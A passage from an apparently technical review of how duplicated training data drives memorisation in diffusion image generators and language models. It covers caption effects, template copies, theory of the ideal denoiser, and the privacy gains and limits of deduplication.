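Varying the captions had a much larger effect than adding copies. One reason is that images were repeated many times even in the run without extra copies. Training used 100,000 updates of 16 images each, so each of the 10,000 images appeared about 160 times on average. With a single caption per image, each pairing of image and caption also appeared about 160 times, compared with only about eight times with 21 captions.

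Adding duplicates with varied captions slightly reduced the model's copying of training images. Training length was fixed and the duplicates took the place of other images, so the model saw those images, each with a single caption, less often. This may explain part of the reduction.

A fixed caption matters, probably because a diffusion model has to rely on the caption when training adds so much noise that almost nothing of the image remains visible. If a caption has always come with the same image, the network can reduce its loss by predicting that image. If the image comes with many captions, the network sees each pairing less often and has less opportunity to learn it.

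Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory. They tested this on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, by changing only the type of caption:

- Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image", which gives the network no way to tell the images apart.
- It was highest when each image had its own description.
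- With a unique string of six random tokens for each image, it was lower than with descriptions, so a caption works best as a key if it also relates to the content.

A model is therefore more likely to copy an image that always has the same caption, but less likely to copy when all images share one caption. Varying an image's captions reduces copying less when those captions are similar. It helped less on Imagenette than on the LAION images because the captioning model wrote very similar captions for each Imagenette image.

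Generation can strengthen the effect of the key. Most systems make two estimates of the final picture at each step, one using the prompt and one without it, and combine them as

guided estimate = *u* + *g* × (*c* − *u*)

where *u* is the estimate without the prompt, *c* is the estimate with it, and *g* is a number above 1, often about 7. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, show mathematically that if the loss on a caption and its image is low enough, *c* can already be close to the training image at the first step, when the input is pure noise. The formula then exaggerates whatever distinguishes that image from the average training image.

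Their proof assumes that the network makes the best possible predictions, but its result matches what happens in real models. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* found that copied images have clear edges after a single denoising step, while other images are still blurry. Checking for these edges is a way to test for memorised captions that needs thousands of times less computation than generating 500 full images for each caption.

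A language model usually reproduces a passage when prompted with the words before it, so every exact copy of the passage in the training data also repeats the prompt. An image generator is prompted with a caption, which is separate from the image, so developers can keep every copy of an image and vary only the captions. Changing the prompt after training also reduces copying. In the run with extra copies and fixed captions, adding or replacing random words in the prompts lowered the similarity from 0.663 to 0.555.

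### Images copied without duplicates

Somepalli and colleagues (2022) compared three models trained without captions on 300, 3,000 and about 30,000 photographs of faces. They trained the first two themselves and used an existing model for the full set. The model trained on 300 faces mostly produced near-copies of them, and the one trained on 3,000 did so occasionally. The model trained on the full set produced faces that were similar to the training images but not identical.

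The small sets probably contained no duplicates, but because they were small, the models saw every image many times during training, and this repetition is what matters. Somepalli and colleagues point out that copying every image in a dataset 1,000 times would not change the resulting model if the number of updates stayed the same, because the model would see each image just as often.

Some images also need fewer repeats than others. In the run on 10,000 LAION images without extra copies, generated pictures were more similar to their closest training image if that image was simple. The correlation between similarity and complexity was −0.32 when complexity was measured by the variety of pixel brightness, and −0.29 when it was measured by compressed file size. This is probably because a simple image, such as a logo on a white background, has few details to learn, so a model can reproduce it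 closely after fewer views. Duan and colleagues similarly found that simpler text passages needed fewer repeats.

The correlation is weak, however, with complexity accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity. Part of the correlation may come from SSCD itself, which sometimes gives high similarity scores to unrelated pictures with plain textures.

Other evidence also suggests that some images are easier to memorise than others. Nasr and colleagues trained diffusion models and a GAN, an older type of image generator, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. They extracted 1,280 images from the diffusion models and 361 from the GAN, and 244 images appeared in both sets. If both types of model had memorised images at random, the sets would have shared only about 10.

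Images that a model copies easily are not necessarily easy to detect with a membership test. Nasr and colleagues also inserted canaries made of random noise, which are as complex as an image can be, and some reached the highest possible exposure after only two insertions. In their membership tests on CIFAR-10, the training images that were easiest to detect looked unlike the rest of the dataset, while the hardest all had duplicates. Duplicates make these tests less reliable, much as near-copies of news articles do for text.

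### Removing and adding duplicates

To test deduplication, Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The number of training images they could extract from about a million generated pictures fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The comparison may not be exact, because they describe the 1,280 as the total from 16 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset, but mention only one model trained on the deduplicated data.

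Nasr and colleagues expect deduplication to work much better on larger datasets, because duplication and extraction were much more closely related in Stable Diffusion. Their choice of duplicated images accounts for some of that relationship, but a difference is also likely because developers train on small datasets for many epochs, so the model sees even unique images often. In a dataset of billions, a model sees most images only a few times, so copies account for more of the repetition.

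Results from the two main versions of Stable Diffusion fit this expectation. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* reports 71 exact copies from version 1 and 4 from version 2, whose developers had removed duplicates using a perceptual hash. The versions also differ in other ways, so deduplication may not explain the whole drop.

Adding duplicates has the opposite effect, and the memorisation can be confined to the repeated images. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with a duplicated subset. The model generated both near-copies of training images and new pictures with no close match. It had memorised the duplicated subset while learning to generate new images from the rest.

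Copied images also strongly activated a few of the network's internal units, while new images produced more even activity across many. A detector based on this difference separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.998. The test was easy, though, because it included only images with an SSCD similarity above 0.9 or below 0.5, not the ambiguous ones in between.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, measured how duplicates affect fine-tuning. They trained LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that teach an existing image generator a new subject or style. The training data included 50 images repeated 50 times each. The table gives the average SSCD similarity between these images and the pictures generated from their captions, with and without the repeats.

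| Images | SD 1.5, repeated | SD 1.5, deduplicated | SDXL, repeated | SDXL, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Artworks | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Pokémon | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Deduplication helped in every case, but much more for faces than for the other images. Similarity stayed above 0.5 throughout, possibly because the model still saw each remaining image several times during fine-tuning. Pokémon drawings also share a style, so a new one may resemble a training image without being a copy. Duplication was more extreme in this experiment than in a typical web dataset, since the 2,500 repeated items outnumbered the roughly 800 images in the Pokémon set by three to one.

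### Copies of part of an image

Removing duplicates does much less to prevent partial copying. Online shops often show the same photograph of a room with dozens of different carpets. Each version counts as a separate image, but a model can memorise the room they share and fill in a new carpet each time. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* calls these outputs "template verbatims" and detects them by ignoring the region that varies.

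| Model | Training data deduplicated | Exact copies found | Template copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Not disclosed | 2 | 8 |

Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, exact copies fell by 94% but template copies by only 53%. The source images of template copies had few whole-image duplicates, so a standard duplicate search would have kept most of them. The counts for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are not comparable with the others, because those tests used only prompts that had looked suspicious on Stable Diffusion 1, about 500 for DeepFloyd IF and 100 for Midjourney.

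Ordinary prompts can also produce template copies. For *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) collected 108 short product names from shopping sites, including sites that automatically place customers' designs on stock photographs. They combined each name with simple descriptions, such as "Floral" in "Floral iPhone Case", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find templates, they masked the part of each picture that carried the design and compared the rest. They also added matches they found by eye.

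Of the 108 names, 43 produced at least one template, for a total of 67 templates. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled the shirt. A user entering that prompt would not have asked for anyone in particular, whereas Nasr and colleagues had recovered a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz by using her name as the prompt.

Yarkoni and colleagues needed far fewer prompts than earlier searches, partly because they chose product names likely to have templates and counted partial copies. They also found that a single product name could bring up several templates, mixed with new pictures, so a test that looks for many identical pictures from one prompt may miss the templates.

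Partial copies are also harder to measure. If a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, a standard distance between whole images cannot be very small for both photographs unless the photographs are close to each other. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues therefore also compared images piece by piece and used the highest similarity between any two corresponding pieces. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) confirms that existing methods for measuring, detecting and reducing memorisation work less well when a model copies only part of an image.

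A template resembles a fuzzy duplicate of a text, with most of the content fixed and a small part replaced. Other near-copies of images have no close equivalent in text. Cropping, flipping or recolouring a photograph can change nearly every pixel value while leaving the subject easy to recognise. The training procedure may also create such copies, for example by flipping images at random or cutting a different square from a wide photograph each time. A strict pixel comparison misses these altered copies in both the dataset and the model's output.

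Shilov and colleagues expressed the effect of a fuzzy duplicate as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. None of these image studies made that comparison for cropped or recoloured images, so we don't know how much such near-copies add to memorisation.

### Newer image generators

Much of the recent research still tests models from 2022 and 2023. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, write that near-duplicate copies are "rare and difficult to elicit from modern models", and they included only about 25 in a test set of 1,200 image pairs. But they tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two other models from the same period, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

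Their experiments do support the use of varied captions. During training, they used an object detector to add details to the captions about what an image shows and where, such as a dog in the top left corner, and sampled a different version of the caption each time. This reduced copying without making the pictures worse.

*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spreads an existing model's attention more evenly over neighbouring words in the prompt during the early steps, then strengthens the influence of all the words. In tests on 500 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 in version 2.0, the pictures became less similar to the training images and still followed the prompts. The method also reduced template copying in DeepFloyd IF, a model that copies templates even though it was trained on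 deduplicated data.

Yu and colleagues downloaded 20 publicly shared LoRAs that make Flux, a newer model, reproduce anime characters, celebrities or protected styles. Without the training images, they could judge only whether a character was recognisable, not whether a picture copied a particular image. The test also concerns what users added through fine-tuning, not what Flux memorised in its original training. To measure memorisation from the original training, researchers would need the developer's images and captions, or at least a reliable list of images with many copies in the data.

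## Why repetition leads to memorisation: the theory

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples in a dataset. If there are *N* examples, counting every copy, and the distinct example *x*ᵢ appears *n*ᵢ times, that average is

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ × loss(*x*ᵢ)

Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so an example with 100 copies has 100 times the weight of an example with one. If a model stores a detail that occurs only in that example, the average loss falls 100 times as much as it would for a single copy. This explains why repetition favours memorisation, but not how steeply memorisation grows with the number of copies or why models never reproduce most of their training data.

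### What a perfect fit would reproduce

A language model with no limits could give each complete passage any probability *q*, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. If passage *x*ᵢ appears *n*ᵢ times among *N* training passages, the average loss, −Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) ln *q*(*x*ᵢ), is lowest when *q*(*x*ᵢ) = *n*ᵢ/*N*. The model would then output only its training data, with each passage appearing in proportion to its number of copies. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* that any generative model that is flexible enough and fitted by maximum likelihood puts all its probability on the training examples.

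Real language models write new text, and their output does not follow these proportions. Kandpal and colleagues' models generated sequences with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one copy, not ten times as often. Weighting text by its number of copies can't produce this difference alone, so the models must fit rare text much less closely than repeated text.

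Repetition may lead to memorisation partly because the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so small improvements multiply. A fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.0052 if each token has a probability of 0.90, and 0.077, about 15 times as high, if each has a probability of 0.95. Lowering the average loss by Δ per token makes a passage of *T* tokens *e*^(*T*Δ) times as likely. Kandpal and colleagues' sequences had roughly 25 tokens, so making one a thousand times as likely would require lowering the loss by only 0.28 per token, for example by raising the typical token probability from 0.70 to 0.92.

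This shows that a moderate change in loss is enough, but it doesn't explain why ten times as many copies should cause a change of that size. The calculation also implies that growth should be steeper for longer passages if the loss per token falls equally, and that growth must slow once the probability of each token is close to 1. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 1 makes a 50-token passage only 1.65 times as likely.

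Greedy decoding distorts the proportions further. If nine copies of the ferry sentence have the boat leaving at six and one has it leaving at seven, greedy decoding always chooses "six". A prefix test would never find the seven o'clock version, even if the model had fitted both versions exactly.

### The ideal denoiser

For image generators that learn to estimate the noise in a picture, the perfect fit has an exact formula. Subtracting the estimated noise gives an estimate of the clean image. Suppose training adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Given a noisy picture *x*, the estimate of the clean image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the training images, each weighted by the probability that *x* was made from it.

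Bayes' rule gives those probabilities. Before looking at *x*, the chance that it came from image *x*ᵢ is *n*ᵢ/*N*. The chance that noise turned *x*ᵢ into *x* is proportional to exp(−|*x* − *x*ᵢ|² / 2σ²), where |*x* − *x*ᵢ| is the distance between the two. The weights are therefore

*w*ᵢ(*x*) = *n*ᵢ exp(−|*x* − *x*ᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ exp(−|*x* − *x*ⱼ|² / 2σ²)

and the ideal estimate is Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*) *x*ᵢ. Baptista and colleagues derive these weights with one term for each training image. Copies add identical terms, which is where the factor *n*ᵢ comes from.

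When there is a lot of noise, many training images have similar weights and the estimate is a blurred average of them. As the noise is removed, the closer the picture gets to one training image, the more weight that image receives and the more strongly the next step pulls the picture towards it, until the picture is an exact copy (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025, *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*).

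To see what extra copies do, take two images a distance *d* apart, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ copies. Consider a point on the line between them, at distance *s* from the first. The two weights are equal when

*n*₁ exp(−*s*² / 2σ²) = *n*₂ exp(−(*d* − *s*)² / 2σ²)

Taking logarithms and solving for *s* gives

*s* = *d*/2 + σ² ln(*n*₁/*n*₂) / *d*

When both images have the same number of copies, the boundary lies halfway between them. Extra copies of the first image move it by σ² ln(*n*₁/*n*₂)/*d* towards the rarer one. The table gives this shift as a fraction of *d*. A shift of more than 0.5 puts the boundary beyond the rarer image.

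| Noise level | 10 times as many copies | 100 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1*d* | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| σ = 0.3*d* | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| σ = *d* | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Copies therefore matter most at the start of generation, when the noise is high. If one image has 100 times as many copies as another and σ is above about a third of *d*, even a noisy picture that exactly matches the rarer image is more likely to have come from the common one. Near the end, copies make almost no difference because the picture is already close to one image. Over many starting points, the ideal process generates each training image in proportion to its number of copies, as the unlimited language model does with passages.

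If the network also receives a caption, *n*ᵢ in the same formula becomes the number of times image *i* appeared with that caption. When only one image has the caption, that image's weight is 1 at every noise level, and the ideal denoiser returns it from pure noise in a single step. This matches the sharp first-step estimates that researchers found for copied images in Stable Diffusion. But if an image had 21 different captions that no other image shared, the ideal denoiser would return it for each of them, so it cannot explain why varied captions reduced copying in Somepalli and colleagues' experiments.

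The ideal denoiser also copies every training image, including those that appear once. Stable Diffusion rarely copies training images, and those it does copy are mostly heavily duplicated, so its network must be far from the ideal.

### Why real networks stop short of the ideal

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the difference to the design of the networks. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the input, and the network applies the same rule at every position. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It matches each small patch of the picture to training patches separately, so different parts can move towards different training images. The result is a mosaic of training patches that may not resemble any single training image. Without the neighbourhood restriction, the denoiser could only produce shifted versions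 of training images.

Their formula predicted individual outputs of small convolutional networks well, with a median *r*² of about 0.95 (1 would be a perfect prediction). For networks that also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, the median fell to 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The theory covers the generation of new images. Large text-to-image models, which use attention heavily, are further from its assumptions.

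Limited training time can also keep a model from memorising its training data. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The models were large enough to memorise every image, but at first they produced only new ones. The number of updates before copying began was roughly proportional to the size of the training set. After 262,144 updates, copies made up 100% of the output for the smaller sets and 1% for the largest.

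In another test, the researchers trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and had both generate pictures from the same noise. Early in training, the pictures were nearly identical, so both models had learned features that the two sets shared. Later, the pictures diverged as each model's output moved towards its own training images.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay using kernel regression, a simplified model that learns some patterns faster than others. To copy an image, the network has to learn a pattern that applies only very close to that image. With *P* training images, each of these patterns has a weight of 1/*P* in the average loss, so the time needed to learn it is proportional to *P*. General features of the data have the same weight however many images there are.

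The argument assumes low noise and training images that are far apart, and the researchers did not test duplicates, but it extends to them easily. An image with *n* copies has a weight of *n*/*P*, so the network should start to copy it after about 1/*n* of the time a single image needs. If training stops between those two times, the model should copy the duplicated images and generalise on the rest.

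One of their findings supports the emphasis on weight. Copying began after about the same number of updates whether each update used a small batch or the whole dataset, even though the network saw every image far more often when it used the whole dataset. On this account, copying depends on an example's share of the average loss and the number of updates the model receives. At a fixed batch size, the number of views is proportional to the product of the two, so it works as a measure in most experiments.

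Their method of detecting copies would have to change for an experiment with duplicated training images. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. If the copied image appears twice in the training data, the two distances are equal and the method misses the copy.

Zhang and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with a duplicated subset, also studied a two-layer network small enough to analyse fully. Each hidden unit has a set of weights with the same shape as an image. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, individual units stored the photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the units stored general features of faces instead.

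For data with some duplicated images, they proved that the training loss has a local minimum in which certain units store the duplicated images while the others capture the statistics of the remaining groups. Their result includes a condition on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. For a duplicated image *x*ᵢ it becomes

*n*ᵢ/*N* > λ/|*x*ᵢ|²

where λ is the strength of the penalty and |*x*ᵢ|² is the sum of the squared pixel values. An image has to make up a minimum share of the data for this solution to exist, so a larger dataset requires more copies. Dilution in the Hubble experiment went in the same direction. The proof assumes well-separated groups of images and a single noise level, and it does not show that training would actually reach this minimum.

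### Why the damage peaks at an intermediate repeat count

Repetition also harms performance on other data, and the harm is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this peak in a linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Their model uses only *m* of the features that affect the answer. They fitted it by ordinary least squares to random inputs and error-free answers.

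The hidden features make each answer a little higher or lower than the visible features would suggest. Across unique examples, these deviations differ and largely cancel out. Across *r* copies of one example, they are identical. The sum of *r* independent deviations has *r* times the variance of one, while the sum of *r* identical deviations has *r*² times the variance. The expected test error is therefore

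*h* × [1 + tr(*B*⁻¹ (*U* + *r*²*D*) *B*⁻¹)], with *B* = *U* + *rD*

Here *U* and *D* are matrices that record how far the unique and the repeated examples extend in each direction of the visible features, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The unavoidable error *h* comes from the hidden features. Without them, *h* would be zero and repetition would do no harm.

A simplified calculation shows where the peak comes from. It uses 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 further rows filled with repeated examples, so the repeated share is always 10%. The calculation assumes that the unique examples cover all directions evenly, and that the repeated examples point in perpendicular directions when there are 100 or fewer distinct ones.

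| Repeats of each example | Distinct repeated examples | Extra test error, % of *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9 |

When examples are repeated only a few times, none has enough weight to distort the model much. As the repeats increase, the model fits each repeated example more closely, including the deviation caused by its hidden features, and applies that deviation to new data. Once the copies outweigh the unique examples in their direction, the fit is nearly exact and more copies change little. Because repeated data makes up a fixed share of the training set, more repeats mean fewer distinct repeated examples, so the distortion affects fewer directions.

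Language models may be damaged for a similar reason, since they too have limited capacity and cannot represent everything that affects the next token. The regression explains why a peak exists but is less useful for predicting where it falls. In the simplified calculation, the worst repeat count is close to the number of unique examples per visible feature, here 90. If the data grew in proportion to the model, this number would stay the same, and a model ten times the size would have a worst subset ten times as large. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' language models, a tenfold increase in size cut the worst repeat count to about a ninth and made the worst subset 90 times as large.

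### How many independent examples a repeated dataset is worth

Kazdan and colleagues approach repetition by asking how much independent information the gradients of a stream of documents contain. Averaging *n* independent gradients reduces random variation by a factor of *n*, but averaging similar ones reduces it less. If a stream consists of *n* random draws from *K* equally common meanings, each in its own wording, the average has as much random variation as one over

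*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + ρₛ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

independent documents. Here ρₛ is the expected similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting the part that all documents share. It is a different quantity from the exact duplicate equivalent ρ.

For a million documents drawn at random from 100,000 meanings, with ρₛ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 999,999/100,000, or almost exactly 6. The million documents are therefore equivalent to about 167,000 independent ones. More draws would help little, because *n*_eff cannot exceed *K*/ρₛ, which is 200,000. If documents with the same meaning are exact copies, ρₛ is 1 and the million are equivalent to about 91,000. This is less than the 100,000 distinct documents because random draws pick some more often than others.

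These gradients become more alike in more capable models, so ρₛ would rise and the same dataset would contain fewer effective documents for a better model. To connect this to performance, Kazdan and colleagues assume that the part of the loss that more data could remove is proportional to *n*_eff^(−α). If α were 0.3, for example, cutting the effective number of documents from a million to a sixth of that would raise that part of the loss by about 71%.

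For datasets in which some meanings are more common than others, they replace *K* with 1/Σ*w*², where *w* is the share of each meaning. The result can be implausibly low. A single text that makes up 1% of the stream brings it below 10,000, even if all the other documents are unique. The formula still correctly describes the variation of the average gradient, but it greatly underestimates what a model could learn from the other 99%.

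The formula also fails to predict two results on general performance. With exact copies, *n*_eff never exceeds the number of distinct documents, yet in Chai and Xiong's experiment, four epochs over 1 billion tokens were worth 3.43 billion new tokens. The formula measures the information in the data, but early in training a model still gains from further updates on data it has already seen. The second result is that when repeats make up a fixed share of the stream, the damage peaks and then recedes as the repeated subset gets smaller. The formula predicts that the damage keeps increasing, because *n*_eff keeps falling.

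### Why a model may need to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a classifier may need to memorise training examples to be accurate. His definition of memorisation is close to counterfactual memorisation, but concerns only an example's label. A model has memorised the label if it predicts it correctly after training on the example and probably would not otherwise.

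In his model, the data come from many subpopulations, such as species in a collection of animal photographs, and some are much rarer than others. Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs. A tenth of all photographs show 1,000 uncommon species, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Another tenth show a million extremely rare species, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million. The remaining photographs show common animals.

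About 368 of the uncommon species will appear exactly once in the training set, along with about 1,000 of the extremely rare ones. A classifier that memorises the names of those 368 species can recognise them in 3.7% of future photographs. The 1,000 extremely rare species will make up only 0.01% of future photographs, so memorising their names is almost useless. But a single photograph is not enough to determine whether a species is uncommon or extremely rare, so the classifier has to memorise both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

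*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group. A model that learns from rare examples will therefore also learn some mistakes, and memorising becomes harmful if there are too many of them.

The argument assumes that rare groups make up a substantial part of the data and that the model cannot work out their labels from other groups. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting experiments on image classification from Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and later ones on language. It also warns that it is unclear how far the theoretical result applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting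 that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Feldman's theory gives much more reason to memorise examples seen once than repeated ones. If a species appears in 50 different photographs, the classifier can learn what they have in common, and leaving out one photograph makes little difference. Fifty copies of the same photograph violate the theory's assumption of independent draws. They make the species look common, but contain no more information about it than one copy. In this model, deduplication therefore does not reduce accuracy, whereas preventing a classifier from memorising single examples would reduce its accuracy on rare groups.

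The theory does not predict that models will recite text they have seen once. Remembering which species a photograph shows takes far less information than reproducing the photograph, and a language model can learn a rare fact without learning the wording of its source. The theory also does not show that a model will memorise what it needs. In Hubble, single copies had almost no measurable effect on average. This is consistent with Feldman's result if the models were less accurate on rare material than they could have been.

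## What deduplication does for privacy, and what it leaves exposed

Duplicated text gets more weight in training, so removing the copies should reduce memorisation most for the text that models reproduce most often. Lee and colleagues tested this by training three language models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

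Each model generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. A token counted as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurred word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Memorised tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. After two epochs, the factor was 6 to 9, partly because copying had increased in both deduplicated models. A second epoch repeats every document, including those that had no copies. But there was only one model of this size for each dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

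Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text. On validation examples without near-duplicates, all three models had similar perplexity. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered perplexity by almost 3 points. For comparison, perplexity varied by about 1 point among smaller models that differed only in their random starting values. The deduplicated models did worse only on validation examples with near-duplicates in C4's training data, which the original model could have memorised.

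Kandpal and colleagues then measured how much training data an attacker could recover from two of these models, the original and the one trained without repeated passages. They took a million samples from each and found 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from the training data in the original model's samples and 68,090 in the deduplicated model's, a 21-fold reduction.

An attacker must also work out which parts of the output are copied. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their three membership tests. Each test compares the model's perplexity on a text with a measure of how easy the text is to predict.

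| Measure of how easy the text is | AUC, original | AUC, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Length after compression | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| The model's perplexity on the text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity of a second model, GPT-2 small | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication made copied text much rarer, but the best test still detected it almost as well as before. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages a deduplicated model still copies may be unusual in some way that makes them easy to detect.

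### Smaller effects in other tests

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports a much smaller benefit for the same models. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of passages from C4, grouped by how often they occurred in the original dataset. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original data. Deduplication did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that the filters missed some copies, since no practical method finds every near-duplicate.

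Results with and without prompts probably differ because a model without a prompt has to produce the beginning of a passage before it can continue it. Removing copies makes the model much less likely to produce that beginning. When a prompt supplies the beginning, a few surviving near-copies may be enough to keep the original continuation the most probable one. If so, deduplication protects better against accidental copying than against extraction by someone who already has part of the text.

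The effect was also small in the Pythia models, whose developers trained one set on The Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether they reproduced the next 32. The largest model trained on the original Pile, with 12 billion parameters, reproduced them for 1.62% of sequences, and the models trained on the deduplicated version did so only slightly less often.

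Biderman and colleagues point out that the deduplicated models were trained for 1.5 epochs, which may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication. A 32-token match is also easier to guess than a 50-token match, and deduplication does not prevent correct guesses.

The OPT models, which Meta trained on deduplicated data that overlaps with The Pile, seem to show a much larger benefit. The version with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of The Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. But Meta also left out parts of The Pile and added other sources, so *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* does not attribute the difference to deduplication alone.

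### What remains after deduplication

Many of the remaining copies are fuzzy duplicates. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined in The Pile had at least one fuzzy duplicate with no more than four replaced tokens. About 10% had as many fuzzy duplicates as exact ones, so counting only exact copies would miss half of their duplicates.

People can also deliberately create copies that survive deduplication. A copyright trap is an invented passage that an author hides in a web page so that a membership test can later show whether a model trained on the page. The trap needs many copies to work, but deduplication removes exact copies, so Shilov and colleagues replaced four of the 100 tokens in each one. With ten versions of each trap in the training data, the membership test's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies. Four replacements spread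 evenly through the passage are enough to avoid a typical search for shared runs of 50 tokens.

Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything, including text that should not be in the data at all, such as the bank passwords and medical records that Lee and colleagues give as examples. A model that saw such a text only once is unlikely to output it, and an attacker would have trouble recognising it. About one in 1,000 of the 100-character stretches that Kandpal and colleagues generated was copied from the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one in 11 of the stretches that their best test flagged would be real copies if all the copied text had appeared once in training, compared with about three in eight if it had all been heavily repeated.

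A third problem is private information that appears in many documents with different wording. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), a news article from Imperial College London, describes a team working on a confidential project. One person asks a chatbot to improve an email, another to rewrite some slides and a third to draft talking points. If the provider trains on these conversations, deduplication will probably keep all of them, even though they concern the same project.

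The article draws this conclusion from Shilov and colleagues' research, but their experiments measured memorisation of exact wording. The name-only tests in Hubble are better evidence for the risk, since the 8B model did better on them at high repeat counts when trained on reworded biographies.

One way to deal with repeated personal details is to search for the details themselves. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) removed training examples that contained duplicate email addresses, whatever the surrounding text. This can work for email addresses and phone numbers, which have a recognisable format. It is much harder to find every description of an illness or a confidential project.

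### The cost of a stricter threshold

Deduplication halved the data that became SlimPajama, and the first two stages of Olmo 3's process removed three-quarters of its web documents. But according to Chudnovsky and colleagues, widely used datasets such as FineWeb-Edu and Dolma still contain near-duplicates, text from templates and redundant pages after aggressive deduplication.

A search for shared runs of 20 tokens would catch many fuzzy duplicates that a 50-token search misses. But Shilov and colleagues warn that it could remove valuable text and leave documents that no longer make sense. For example, Lee and colleagues note that the line crediting an author often appears in many documents, so a program might delete the credit and keep the text it refers to.

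Wang and colleagues' line counts give a rough idea of how much text stricter deduplication would remove. After MinHash deduplication, lines that occurred more than once still made up 45.8% of their corpus. Keeping only one copy of each line would delete between 32% and 40% of the remaining text, including some that a developer might want. It is unclear how much this would hurt a model's performance, because Shilov and colleagues did not train models on more strictly deduplicated data.

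### Differential privacy and copies

Deduplication makes memorisation less likely but guarantees nothing about any particular text. Differential privacy does provide a guarantee, by limiting how much one example can affect the model. Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra example. Training involves random choices, so either set could lead to many different models. A training procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible models,

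P(model in *S*, with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × P(model in *S*, without it)

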